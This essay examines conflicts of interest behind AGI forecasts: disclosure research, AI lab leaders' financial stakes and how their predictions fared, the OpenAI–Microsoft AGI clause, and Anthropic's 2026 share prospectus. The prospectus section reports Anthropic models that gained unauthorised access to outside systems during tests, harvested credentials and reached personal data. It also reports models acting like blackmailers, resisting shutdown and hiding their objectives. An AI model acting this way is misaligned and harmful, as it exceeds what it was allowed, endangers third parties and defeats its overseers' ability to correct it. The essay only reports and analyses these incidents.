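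Other experiments have found that disclosure improves advice. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In one by Koch and Schmidt, for example, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and feedback exposed the many who gave advice outside it. Doctors and financial advisers can usually claim to have believed what they said. Cain has a professional stake in this argument, as a co-author of the original experiments. But researchers on the other side have conceded part of it, acknowledging that when listeners in one experiment could punish bad advice, the penalty was more certain than it would be in real life.

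The adviser's profession may matter too. In Sah's *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (2019), disclosure tended to increase bias among ordinary participants playing financial advisers and to reduce it among those playing medical advisers. Among real financial and medical professionals, it typically reduced bias. Sah attributes these results to disclosure reminding people of the norms of their role. Cain and Banker reply that disclosure in these experiments reduced deliberate lying, which is easier to give up than a bias the adviser is unaware of.

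Like the advice in the original experiments, a prediction about AGI can nearly always pass as sincere. AI forecasters have no shared professional code that puts the listener first, so the more encouraging results for doctors may not apply to them.

### How doctors respond to a funding statement

Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, tested whether doctors discount a trial because of who paid for it. They gave 269 American internists summaries of three trials, each of a different invented drug. Each summary described a trial of high, medium or low rigour, and listed its funder as a large drug company or the National Institutes of Health (the American government's medical research agency), or listed no funder.

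The doctors recognised the differences in rigour, but they were also less willing to believe and act on company-funded trials. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that this drop in confidence was similar for strong and weak trials. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, reported that this troubled the team because they thought a trial's rigour should matter more than its funding.

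The Cochrane review helps justify the doctors' lower trust in manufacturer-funded trials. If standard measures of rigour do not explain why these trials report more favourable results, a rigorous trial can still be biased, and it makes sense to trust it somewhat less. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* makes a similar argument about flaws that readers cannot see, such as withheld data and unpublished trials, but adds that nobody knows how much less to trust the trials. The experiment therefore shows that doctors adjusted in a reasonable direction, but not whether they adjusted too much.

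It may also exaggerate how much doctors adjust in practice. The participants knew that the trials were invented and that the experiment was about funding, as NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) points out. Experiments that hid their purpose have mostly found no effect:

- Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave 354 French general practitioners one summary each, drawn from 75 real industry-funded trials. Adding the funder and the authors' interests lowered confidence by 0.4 points out of 10, which was not significant. The sample was large enough to detect only a large effect, and a fall of up to 1.3 points remains possible.
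- Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, surveyed 395 Dutch psychiatrists about an invented antipsychotic. They rated the trial's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when a company had funded it and 4.76 when the summary mentioned no company. Yet they agreed strongly, at 8 out of 10, that drug companies can influence results.
- Schroter, Pakpoor and colleagues, in *Effect of Different Financial Competing Interest Statements on Readers' Perceptions*, found no effect on the confidence of 749 British doctors in articles about gout and dyspepsia, although fewer than one in ten of the doctors they invited had volunteered.

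The strongest evidence comes from real decisions. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review*, worked with a leading journal of emergency medicine for almost four years. Some reviewers of each paper received the authors' disclosures and others did not. When the authors had a conflict to disclose, reviewers who knew about it gave an average score of 2.96 out of 5, compared with 2.85 from those who did not. The confidence interval rules out the disclosure lowering scores by more than about 0.05 points. The reviewers said that conflicts were important and that they could correct for them. When asked what score they would have given in the other group, they gave almost the same number.

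These doctors and reviewers believed in discounting for conflicts of interest, but most did not do it when they were focused on the work itself. The same could easily happen to someone who knows that a forecaster owns shares in an AI company but is absorbed in the forecaster's argument.

### When readers discount too much

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also reduce trust in advice that is demonstrably good. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, ran six experiments with 1,766 participants, who had all the information they needed to see that the advice was sound. Disclosure still made them trust the adviser less and want a different one. This effect was smaller when they learned that the conflict came from circumstances outside the adviser's control, such as how the whole profession is paid. Advice that went against the adviser's own interest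 increased trust, though not always by enough to offset the effect of disclosure.

Sah and Feiler measured trust in the adviser, and people can distrust an adviser but still follow good advice. Even so, participants who could judge the advice directly gave weight to a fact that gave them no more information about its quality. A reader does the same by rejecting a forecast because a chip maker published it, when the data and calculations are public and sound.

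It makes more sense to discount the parts of a forecast that outsiders cannot check, such as how an AI company chose which test scores to release. An academic with no stake in the forecast can also carry the company's bias into a timeline by extrapolating from those scores, and the academic's disclosure statement would not reveal it.

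## Laboratory leaders who give dates for AGI while raising money

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX, and runs the car maker Tesla. All four have published dates for AGI or something close to it, and some of those dates have passed. They also all have a conflict of interest, though their stakes differ greatly.

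### What each leader has at stake

Amodei's stake is the easiest to value, because Anthropic had to publish it before its flotation. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he holds about 240.6 million shares, or 1.4% of the company. At the price investors paid in a private round in May and June 2026, those shares were worth $14.2 billion. At the flotation price of $83, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November, they were worth about $20 billion. That gain is more than 300 times his pay for 2025. *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that most of that pay was in stock. The founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, which reduces their personal gain, but they still have a reason to want a high share price, because it would let them give more.

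Anthropic's seven founders also have unusual control. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board, but Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside shareholders would therefore find it hard to remove Amodei over a failed forecast.

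Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly, and he told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in the company. In May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer challenged that testimony because it left out an indirect interest, The Mendocino Voice reported. Altman confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI's board discussed giving him shares in 2024, but he received none in the company's October 2025 restructuring. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, reports that he now regrets not taking any, because people distrust a chief executive without shares.

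Altman's other investments are worth far more than this small stake in OpenAI. The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) describes a court exhibit listing his holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Most of the value was a $1.7 billion stake in Helion Energy, which is developing fusion power. Rapid growth in AI would create heavy demand for electricity, so Altman can profit from the expectation of that growth without owning OpenAI.

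Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 and works for its parent company, Alphabet, which does not publish his shareholding. Google funds DeepMind from its profits, so he does not have to raise money for it, but he also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that raised $600 million from investors in March 2025. Alphabet also has a financial interest in the forecasts of a rival, Anthropic, because Google and Amazon together own nearly 30% of it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

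Musk has the most at stake. SpaceX went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, as Oreskovic (2026) notes in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, and Fortune soon called him a trillionaire. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* adds that SpaceX's two classes of shares give him significant voting power. In November 2025 Tesla shareholders approved a pay package for him that could be worth about $1 trillion, in twelve instalments. For each instalment, Tesla has to reach both a market value, starting at $2 trillion, and an operating target, such as a million robotaxis in service. An optimistic forecast can raise Tesla's market value even if it is wrong, but it cannot put robotaxis into service.

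### The dates they gave

In August 2023 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI might be two or three years from seeming like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) described a much more capable system, "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. He wrote that it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) said powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, but could also take longer.

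Altman wrote in *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might be "a few thousand days" away. Two to three thousand days from then would be 2030 to 2032. In January 2025 he told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. *Reflections*, an essay he published the same month, said the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) predicted systems that could "figure out novel insights" in 2026 and, less confidently, robots doing real-world tasks in 2027.

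Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, including the ability to invent a major scientific theory. In May 2023 he said it could be a few years away, "maybe within a decade". In February 2024 he told Patel he would not be surprised to see AGI-like systems within ten years. His estimate was three to five years in January 2025 and five to ten years that spring. By January 2026 he was giving a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade.

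Musk told the *New York Times* in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In April 2024 he defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human, and expected it "probably next year, within two years". At Davos in January 2026 he said it might come by the end of that year and would come no later than 2027. He has also been forecasting self-driving cars for over a decade. In December 2015 he promised full autonomy in about two years, and in October 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis in 2020, and in July 2025 he promised robotaxis for about half the American population by the end of that year.

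### Forecasts and funding on one timeline

| Date | Forecast | Money raised or sought at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Amodei: educated conversation in two or three years | Amazon agrees in September to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic |
| February 2024 | Hassabis: AGI-like systems possible within ten years | None for DeepMind |
| April 2024 | Musk: AI smarter than any human within two years | xAI raises $6 billion in May |
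| September 2024 | Altman: superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in October |
| October 2024 | Amodei: powerful AI as early as 2026 | Amazon invests another $4 billion in November |
| January 2025 | Altman: AGI by January 2029 | OpenAI announces a $40 billion round in March |
| January 2025 | Hassabis: AGI in three to five years | None for DeepMind |
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI writes 90% of code within six months | Anthropic had raised $3.5 billion a week earlier |
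| Spring 2025 | Hassabis: AGI in five to ten years | None for DeepMind |
| January 2026 | Amodei: powerful AI in as little as one to two years | Anthropic raises $30 billion in February |
| January 2026 | Musk: AI smarter than any human by 2027 | xAI raises $20 billion in the same month |
| May 2026 | – | Anthropic raises money at a valuation of $965 billion |
| June 2026 | – | SpaceX raises $75 billion; OpenAI files confidentially for a flotation |
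| July 2026 | Altman: the singularity is already here | OpenAI's filing is a month old |
| November 2026 | – | Anthropic floats at about $1.5 trillion; OpenAI reportedly raises $11 billion at $1.25 trillion |

The sums grew much larger in 2026. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion after the May round, and Oreskovic reports that the company's flotation raised another $79.4 billion. OpenAI was worth about $850 billion in the spring (Richmond, 2026, *Sam Altman's OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO, Eyes $850+ Billion Valuation*). In September Altman ruled out going public that year, citing safety (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*), but in October the company was still seeking about $30 billion in private money (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI wants to push its valuation above 1.4 trillion dollars*). The $11 billion in the last row comes from Deutscher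 (2026), *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

amrithk, in *AGI Timelines Are All Over the Map*, writes that Altman's predictions "align perfectly" with funding rounds and recruitment, but gives no dates to support this. The timeline may look like the missing evidence, since most of the forecasts by Amodei, Altman and Musk came within a few months of a large investment. But so would almost any forecast. Anthropic announced new funding in March 2025, September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026, then floated in November. Nearly every day in those twenty months was within three months of one of these events, so Amodei could hardly have given an interview at a time that did not look convenient.

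A forecast and a funding round can also have the same cause. A laboratory that has just trained a much better model has good reason to expect rapid progress, and will find it easier to raise money.

Stronger evidence that fundraising influences forecasts would be a leader bringing a date forward before a funding round and moving it back afterwards, while using the same definition. Amodei's forecasts of powerful AI do not show this pattern. In October 2024 he gave 2026 as his earliest date, and in January 2026 he gave 2027, although Anthropic had become far more valuable in between. Hassabis changed his estimate from 3–5 years to 5–10 years within a few months, with no DeepMind funding round to explain the change. Because timelines vary a good deal even when nobody is raising money, a small shift before a round is hard to interpret.

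The timing of a forecast is more informative when a company seldom raises money. At an investor event in April 2019, Musk promised a million robotaxis. Tesla had not sold new shares to the public since March 2017, but ten days after the event it announced a sale of shares and convertible bonds. The promise probably helped the sale, whether or not Musk believed it. But he made similar promises in years when Tesla had no sale coming, so fundraising cannot fully explain his optimism.

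Some forecasts appear in the fundraising material itself, so their link to fundraising does not depend on timing. In a 2023 presentation to investors, extracts of which TechCrunch published, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. This proves that Anthropic had a financial stake in the forecast, but not that the company disbelieved it.

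### How the forecasts turned out

By early December 2026, ten of these forecasts had come due, and an eleventh, Altman's on novel insights, had come true before its deadline.

| Forecast | Deadline | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI resembles an educated person in an hour's conversation | August 2026 | Chatbots reached this standard | Hit |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | About right at Anthropic, wrong for the software industry | Turns on wording |
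| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | People were still writing much of the world's code | Miss |
| Altman: agents may join the workforce and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Agents did real programming work; most companies changed little | Turns on wording |
| Altman: AI finds novel insights | End of 2026 | AI solved open problems in mathematics | Hit |
| Musk: full self-driving in about two years | December 2017 | Drivers still had to supervise | Miss |
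| Musk: a Tesla drives itself across America | End of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip | Miss |
| Musk: more than a million robotaxis | End of 2020 | Tesla had none in service | Miss |
| Musk: AI vastly smarter than people | July 2025 | AI was ahead at some tasks and behind at many | Miss |
| Musk: AI smarter than the smartest human | April 2026 | People still did better at some intellectual work | Miss |
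| Musk: robotaxis for half the American population | End of 2025 | Tesla operated in only a few areas | Miss |

Of these forecasts, two were correct, seven were wrong, and two depend on how the wording is interpreted. Musk made six of the wrong ones. Four of those concern the same self-driving project, so they are closer to one mistake repeated for a decade than to four independent errors. The sample also consists of well-known forecasts, and a spectacular failure is more likely to become well known than a modest success. The sample therefore doesn't provide an overall accuracy rate for laboratory leaders.

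When Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code, he did not mention Anthropic, and most listeners thought he meant programming in general, where the forecast was wrong. In October 2025, about a month after the deadline, he said that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. Many people had dismissed that number as absurd for any serious company. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so readers who ignored the forecast because of Amodei's shares missed a change that was already under way.

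The forecast about conversation also deserves credit, because it came true within the period he gave, though it sounded like a sales pitch in 2023. Altman's prediction of novel insights was vague enough that a minor discovery would have satisfied it, but AI went well beyond that in 2026. Both men said "could" or "likely", which would have partly excused them if they had been wrong. A fair count should take that hedging into account for both hits and misses.

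Some of the wording problems come from reporters. TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* presented *Reflections* as a forecast of AGI in 2025. Altman had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and that agents might start work in 2025. Although he put these two sentences side by side, he gave no date for AGI in that passage. Counting TechRadar's version as his forecast would add a miss to his record for something he did not say.

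Hassabis has no entry in the table because none of his dates for AGI has arrived, partly because he has been cautious and partly because he gives wide ranges that end in the 2030s. Forecasts can also be judged by how far off they were. Musk's 2020 forecast of AGI within five years was wrong, but forecasters on Metaculus then expected it in about 2070 and have since moved their estimate almost four decades earlier. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, Musk's forecast will have been much closer than their 2020 estimate.

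### Whether shares produce short timelines

If owning shares made people predict AGI sooner, the leaders with the largest holdings should give the earliest dates. Musk fits this pattern, but Altman has almost no equity in OpenAI and has still given dates much closer to Amodei's than to Hassabis's. Altman has other reasons to be optimistic, including investors to persuade, a mission and his energy holdings. But if all of these count as stakes, every leader has one, so having a stake cannot explain why their dates differ.

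Hassabis long gave later dates for AGI than his rivals, which fits the idea that people who do not need to raise money are freer to be cautious. It also fits his stricter definition of AGI, since inventing a theory like general relativity is harder than doing most paid work.

Comparing people inside Google holds the employer constant. In May 2025 its co-founder Sergey Brin, who owns a far larger share of Alphabet than Hassabis could plausibly have, said on stage that AGI would arrive just before 2030, and Hassabis said just after. Financial bias would predict an earlier date from the larger shareholder, but the difference is tiny. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and has also long worked for Google, gives even odds of AGI by 2028. He gave the same year in a 2011 interview, before Google bought DeepMind and made its founders rich. Hassabis likewise says that they conceived DeepMind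 in 2010 as a twenty-year project. Because Legg and Hassabis held these beliefs before they became rich, their wealth cannot have created the beliefs, which seem instead to have led to their financial stake.

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told the BBC in November 2025 that there was some "irrationality" in the AI boom and that no company, including his own, would be immune if the boom collapsed. The remark appeared to go against his interest, since his pay depends heavily on Alphabet's share price. But Alphabet makes large profits from advertising, and a collapse would hurt it much less than rivals that depend on investors' money. In August 2025, while OpenAI was attracting money from investors, Altman had said that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. Both men were talking about prices, and a person can consistently think that AGI is close and that many AI companies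 are overvalued. Still, their remarks are evidence against the view that leaders with a stake talk up the market at every opportunity.

### The contract in which AGI changed who owned what

For several years OpenAI had a more specific stake in the meaning of AGI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars.

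According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare this prematurely. OpenAI would regain control of its technology once it declared AGI, so Microsoft benefited from delay. A 2023 agreement reduced the risk to Microsoft by adding a financial test. Willison recounts a report in The Information that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Under the contract, a system could then outperform people at most jobs and still not count as AGI if competition kept its profits low.

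The two companies rewrote the terms in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft received rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI, so it had much less to lose. Some of the old incentive remained, because Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue would end with AGI. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives that share as 20%. If OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, verification a year earlier would save it about $10 billion. Microsoft would lose the same amount but recover some of it through its stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI.

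In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that the payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence would last until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. After these changes, neither company stood to gain under the contract from an earlier or later date for AGI.

The clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI rather than to forecast it, but a short timeline could still have helped in negotiations, since Microsoft would give up more to keep rights that seemed about to expire. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had a reason to set a high bar for AGI. In February 2025 he dismissed companies' declarations of their own AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed faster growth in the world economy as the real test. His argument served Microsoft's interests, but it is reasonable, and many economists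 with no stake in OpenAI would accept it.

OpenAI never declared AGI while the clause was in force, even when it could make the decision alone. The financial test may have prevented it, and a declaration would also have caused a dispute with its main supplier of computing power. Altman did not become more cautious after the clause ended. Three months later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* his view that AI had reached the point of runaway progress. He no longer had a contractual reason to say so, but OpenAI had filed to go public the month before.

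## Anthropic's share prospectus compared with its public forecasts

Amodei made his forecasts of powerful AI in essays and interviews, where a wrong or insincere statement carries little legal risk. Much stricter rules apply to the prospectus for Anthropic's first sale of shares, which the company made public on 26 October 2026. The prospectus covers many of the same subjects as the essays, so readers can compare the company's statements with and without the threat of a lawsuit, much as Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared analysts' recommendations with their earnings forecasts.

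### Who answers for a prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances and its "risk factors", the important reasons the shares might be a bad investment. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft on 1 June. It amended the public version on 2 November, and the registration took effect on 18 November. The SEC reviews these documents but does not vouch for them, as Anthropic had to state on the cover.

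People who buy the shares do much of the enforcement. Under the Securities Act of 1933, they can sue if the registration statement contained an important untruth when it took effect, or left out something investors needed to know to avoid being misled. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Amodei, the other directors and the banks that underwrote the sale are also liable, unless they can show that they investigated carefully and had good reason to believe the document. Buyers can recover losses up to the offering price. Anthropic and some existing shareholders offered 980 million shares at $83 each, so the theoretical maximum recovery is about $81 billion.

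Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements in 1995 to stop shareholders from suing over every missed forecast, but it does not cover a company's first public offering. Anthropic still has some protection, because courts can dismiss a claim about a forecast that came with specific warnings. The Supreme Court also ruled in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it did not hold the opinion it stated, or if it hid facts that undermined that opinion.

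An essay carries much less legal risk than a prospectus. A shareholder who sues over an essay usually has to prove that the author knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A reader who bought no shares has no claim under securities law.

### The length of the risk section

Anthropic's risk factors run to about 69,800 words, roughly 30% of the filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares this with 50,400 words for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta, which went public in 2012. Risk sections have generally become longer since then. Quantinuum's total suggests that a technology company can have a long risk section even if people don't expect its products to endanger humanity. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies IPOs, who similarly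 cautions that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

Only some of the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus concern dangerous AI. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) counts nine about safety. Six of these concern AI itself, including its use in weapons and cyberattacks, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors took up 93 of 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus and 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Musk has publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10–20%, so the difference in length does not correspond to any great difference between the two chief executives' stated fears. Besides AI, SpaceX sells rocket launches and satellite internet, which have their own risks. A fair comparison would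 require checking whether SpaceX's prospectus includes Musk's warning about AI and how it is worded, which page counts do not show.

### Existential risk

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put his p(doom) at 10–25%. Amodei wrote in an essay that it had been clear to Anthropic that AI might one day misbehave in ways that could, in extreme cases, threaten humanity. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

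The equivalent sentence in the prospectus is weaker. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised", inside and outside the company, that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people build and use it without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic gives no probability in that sentence and does not say that it shares the concern. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence in full but reports above the article that Anthropic says its products could pose an existential risk.

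The difference matters legally. People have raised these concerns, so the sentence would be true even if every Anthropic director thought the concerns were absurd. A buyer of the shares could hardly sue over it, so the threat of a lawsuit adds almost nothing to its credibility.

Amodei's percentages may be missing from the prospectus for an innocent reason. A chief executive can offer a personal guess in an interview, but a figure in the prospectus would commit the company, its directors and its underwriters. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that there were 22 underwriters. All of them would have needed reasonable grounds for the figure, and there is no established method for calculating p(doom).

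### AI research and misaligned models

Anthropic was more definite about the systems it already has. In the prospectus, it told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could undermine this work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

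In the November amendment, Anthropic went further and said that, based on its internal estimates and its expectations for future models, it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. This is an easier milestone than Clark's, since people can still be involved in research that AI has accelerated. But a court could order Anthropic to produce its estimates, so this statement is much better evidence of sincerity than the sentence about extinction.

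Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI, as Anthropic's core business plan, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. An investor could take that claim as a warning or as a reason to buy, so it does not count as a statement against interest.

The disclosures about misbehaving models are less flattering. Mills reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to evade oversight. It also told investors that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to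 resist shutdown. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that its models had become better at hiding their objectives, which might make their alignment harder to measure.

Anthropic could lose customers over these admissions, but it had little choice about making them. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Alphabet for describing a security problem as only a possibility after the company had discovered one. A company that knows about such incidents is safer saying that they happened. The admissions are good evidence that the incidents took place, but readers can infer little from them about how dangerous Anthropic expects future models to be.

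### Pace and slowing down alone

Amodei gives dates in his public forecasts. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he expected computing clusters to be large enough by about 2027 to run millions of copies of powerful AI. Ortutay reports that in September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Anthropic had submitted its draft prospectus by then, so the risk of legal liability had evidently not made him more cautious in public.

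In the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that AI would "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with a greater impact than industrialisation or electricity. It also warned that AI's capabilities might advance faster than its own safety measures, but it dated neither statement. Buyers lose the right to sue under the 1933 Act three years after an offering, and "rapidly" is too vague for anyone to prove wrong within that time.

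Anthropic's contracts are better evidence of the pace it expects. Rijo puts its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Directors would be unlikely to sign such contracts unless they expected demand to grow enormously. But they could expect that growth without expecting AI to outperform Nobel prizewinners by 2027, since a much less capable product could also sell very well.

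Anthropic's public position on slowing down closely matches its prospectus. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities, Anthropic once promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in the third version because the overall danger depends on several developers. News Times' *AI could soon improve without human intervention, Anthropic says* (2026) dates the change to February and describes it as a retreat from a key safety pledge. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that if safety requires the industry-wide measures, a company that does less is not safe by its own standard.

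Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its peers worldwide agreed and the agreement could be enforced. Mowshowitz finds the same condition in the prospectus. Anthropic would slow down only with the rest of the industry, though it would let outside evaluators work within the company whether or not others did. The Straits Times adds that Anthropic called the financial return on its safety spending unclear and stressed the need to keep releasing models. Investors therefore heard much the same as the public had months earlier. Anthropic may have changed its policy in February with a flotation in mind, but the dates alone cannot show that.

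### Sincere or softened

*Claude maker warns that advanced AI could be a 'catastrophic' threat* (Keverenge, 2026) notes that the industry's warnings had mostly appeared in interviews, research papers and essays, and that Anthropic was now presenting them to investors. This may suggest that Anthropic was sincere, because if it had exaggerated the danger only to attract attention, it had good reason to drop the subject once false statements could cost it billions and the warnings could frighten investors away.

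But by October, leaving the danger of extinction out of the prospectus would have been legally risky. Amodei and his staff had been warning about it for years, and any investor who lost money after an AI disaster could have quoted Amodei's essays in court. In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the danger, State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) said the company would now have to describe it to the SEC.

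A likelihood ratio shows how much this weakens the evidence that Anthropic believes its own warning. The ratio compares how likely a company that believes the warning is to include it in a prospectus with how likely a company that does not believe it is to do so. Suppose the first company would include it 95% of the time, and the second, having often repeated the warning in public, would include it 80% of the time on its lawyers' advice. The ratio is 95 to 80, or about 1.2. A reader who thought sincerity and insincerity equally likely should raise the chance of sincerity only from 50% to 54%. On the same assumptions, leaving the warning out would have been much stronger evidence, cutting the chance to 20%.

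Mowshowitz argues the opposite, that Anthropic plays the danger down because it wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. In his view, the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and understates what Anthropic would be willing to give up for safety. Mowshowitz has a stake of his own, since he writes a newsletter for readers who worry about AI killing everyone. But anyone can check the prospectus's wording on extinction, which is clearly milder than Amodei's. The disclosures about AI research and misbehaving models fit his argument less well, because in them Anthropic gave investors specific and unwelcome detail.

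The lawyers who draft a prospectus introduce another bias. They have reason to list every danger they can think of, because a company can lose a lawsuit over a risk it left out but almost never over an unnecessary warning. They also have reason to word each warning cautiously, because "may" is harder to disprove than "will". This could explain why the risk section is so long and its sentence on extinction so mild, even if nobody at Anthropic wanted to alarm or reassure investors.

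Legal caution affects public statements too. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) points out that Anthropic lists its own public statements about AI risk as a danger to the business, because opponents could use them against it in court. He also notes that the prospectus presents harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. It mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. This doesn't show that Anthropic doubts these harms, since a harm can be serious without costing shareholders anything.

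### Sincerity and accuracy

Anthropic's prospectus describes the risk of extinction more mildly than its public statements do. Lawyers may have toned down a sincere belief, or the company may never have fully believed its public warning. The comparison could have exposed strategic distortion if Anthropic had told investors that AI was harmless while warning the public that it might kill everyone, but Anthropic did not do that.

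The comparison cannot detect motivated reasoning, because directors who sincerely overrate their technology or underrate its dangers can honestly sign a prospectus. *Omnicare* protects honest opinions that turn out to be wrong. Securities law therefore does little to establish whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 25%. It also has no deterrent effect in the case of human extinction, because no lawsuit could follow.

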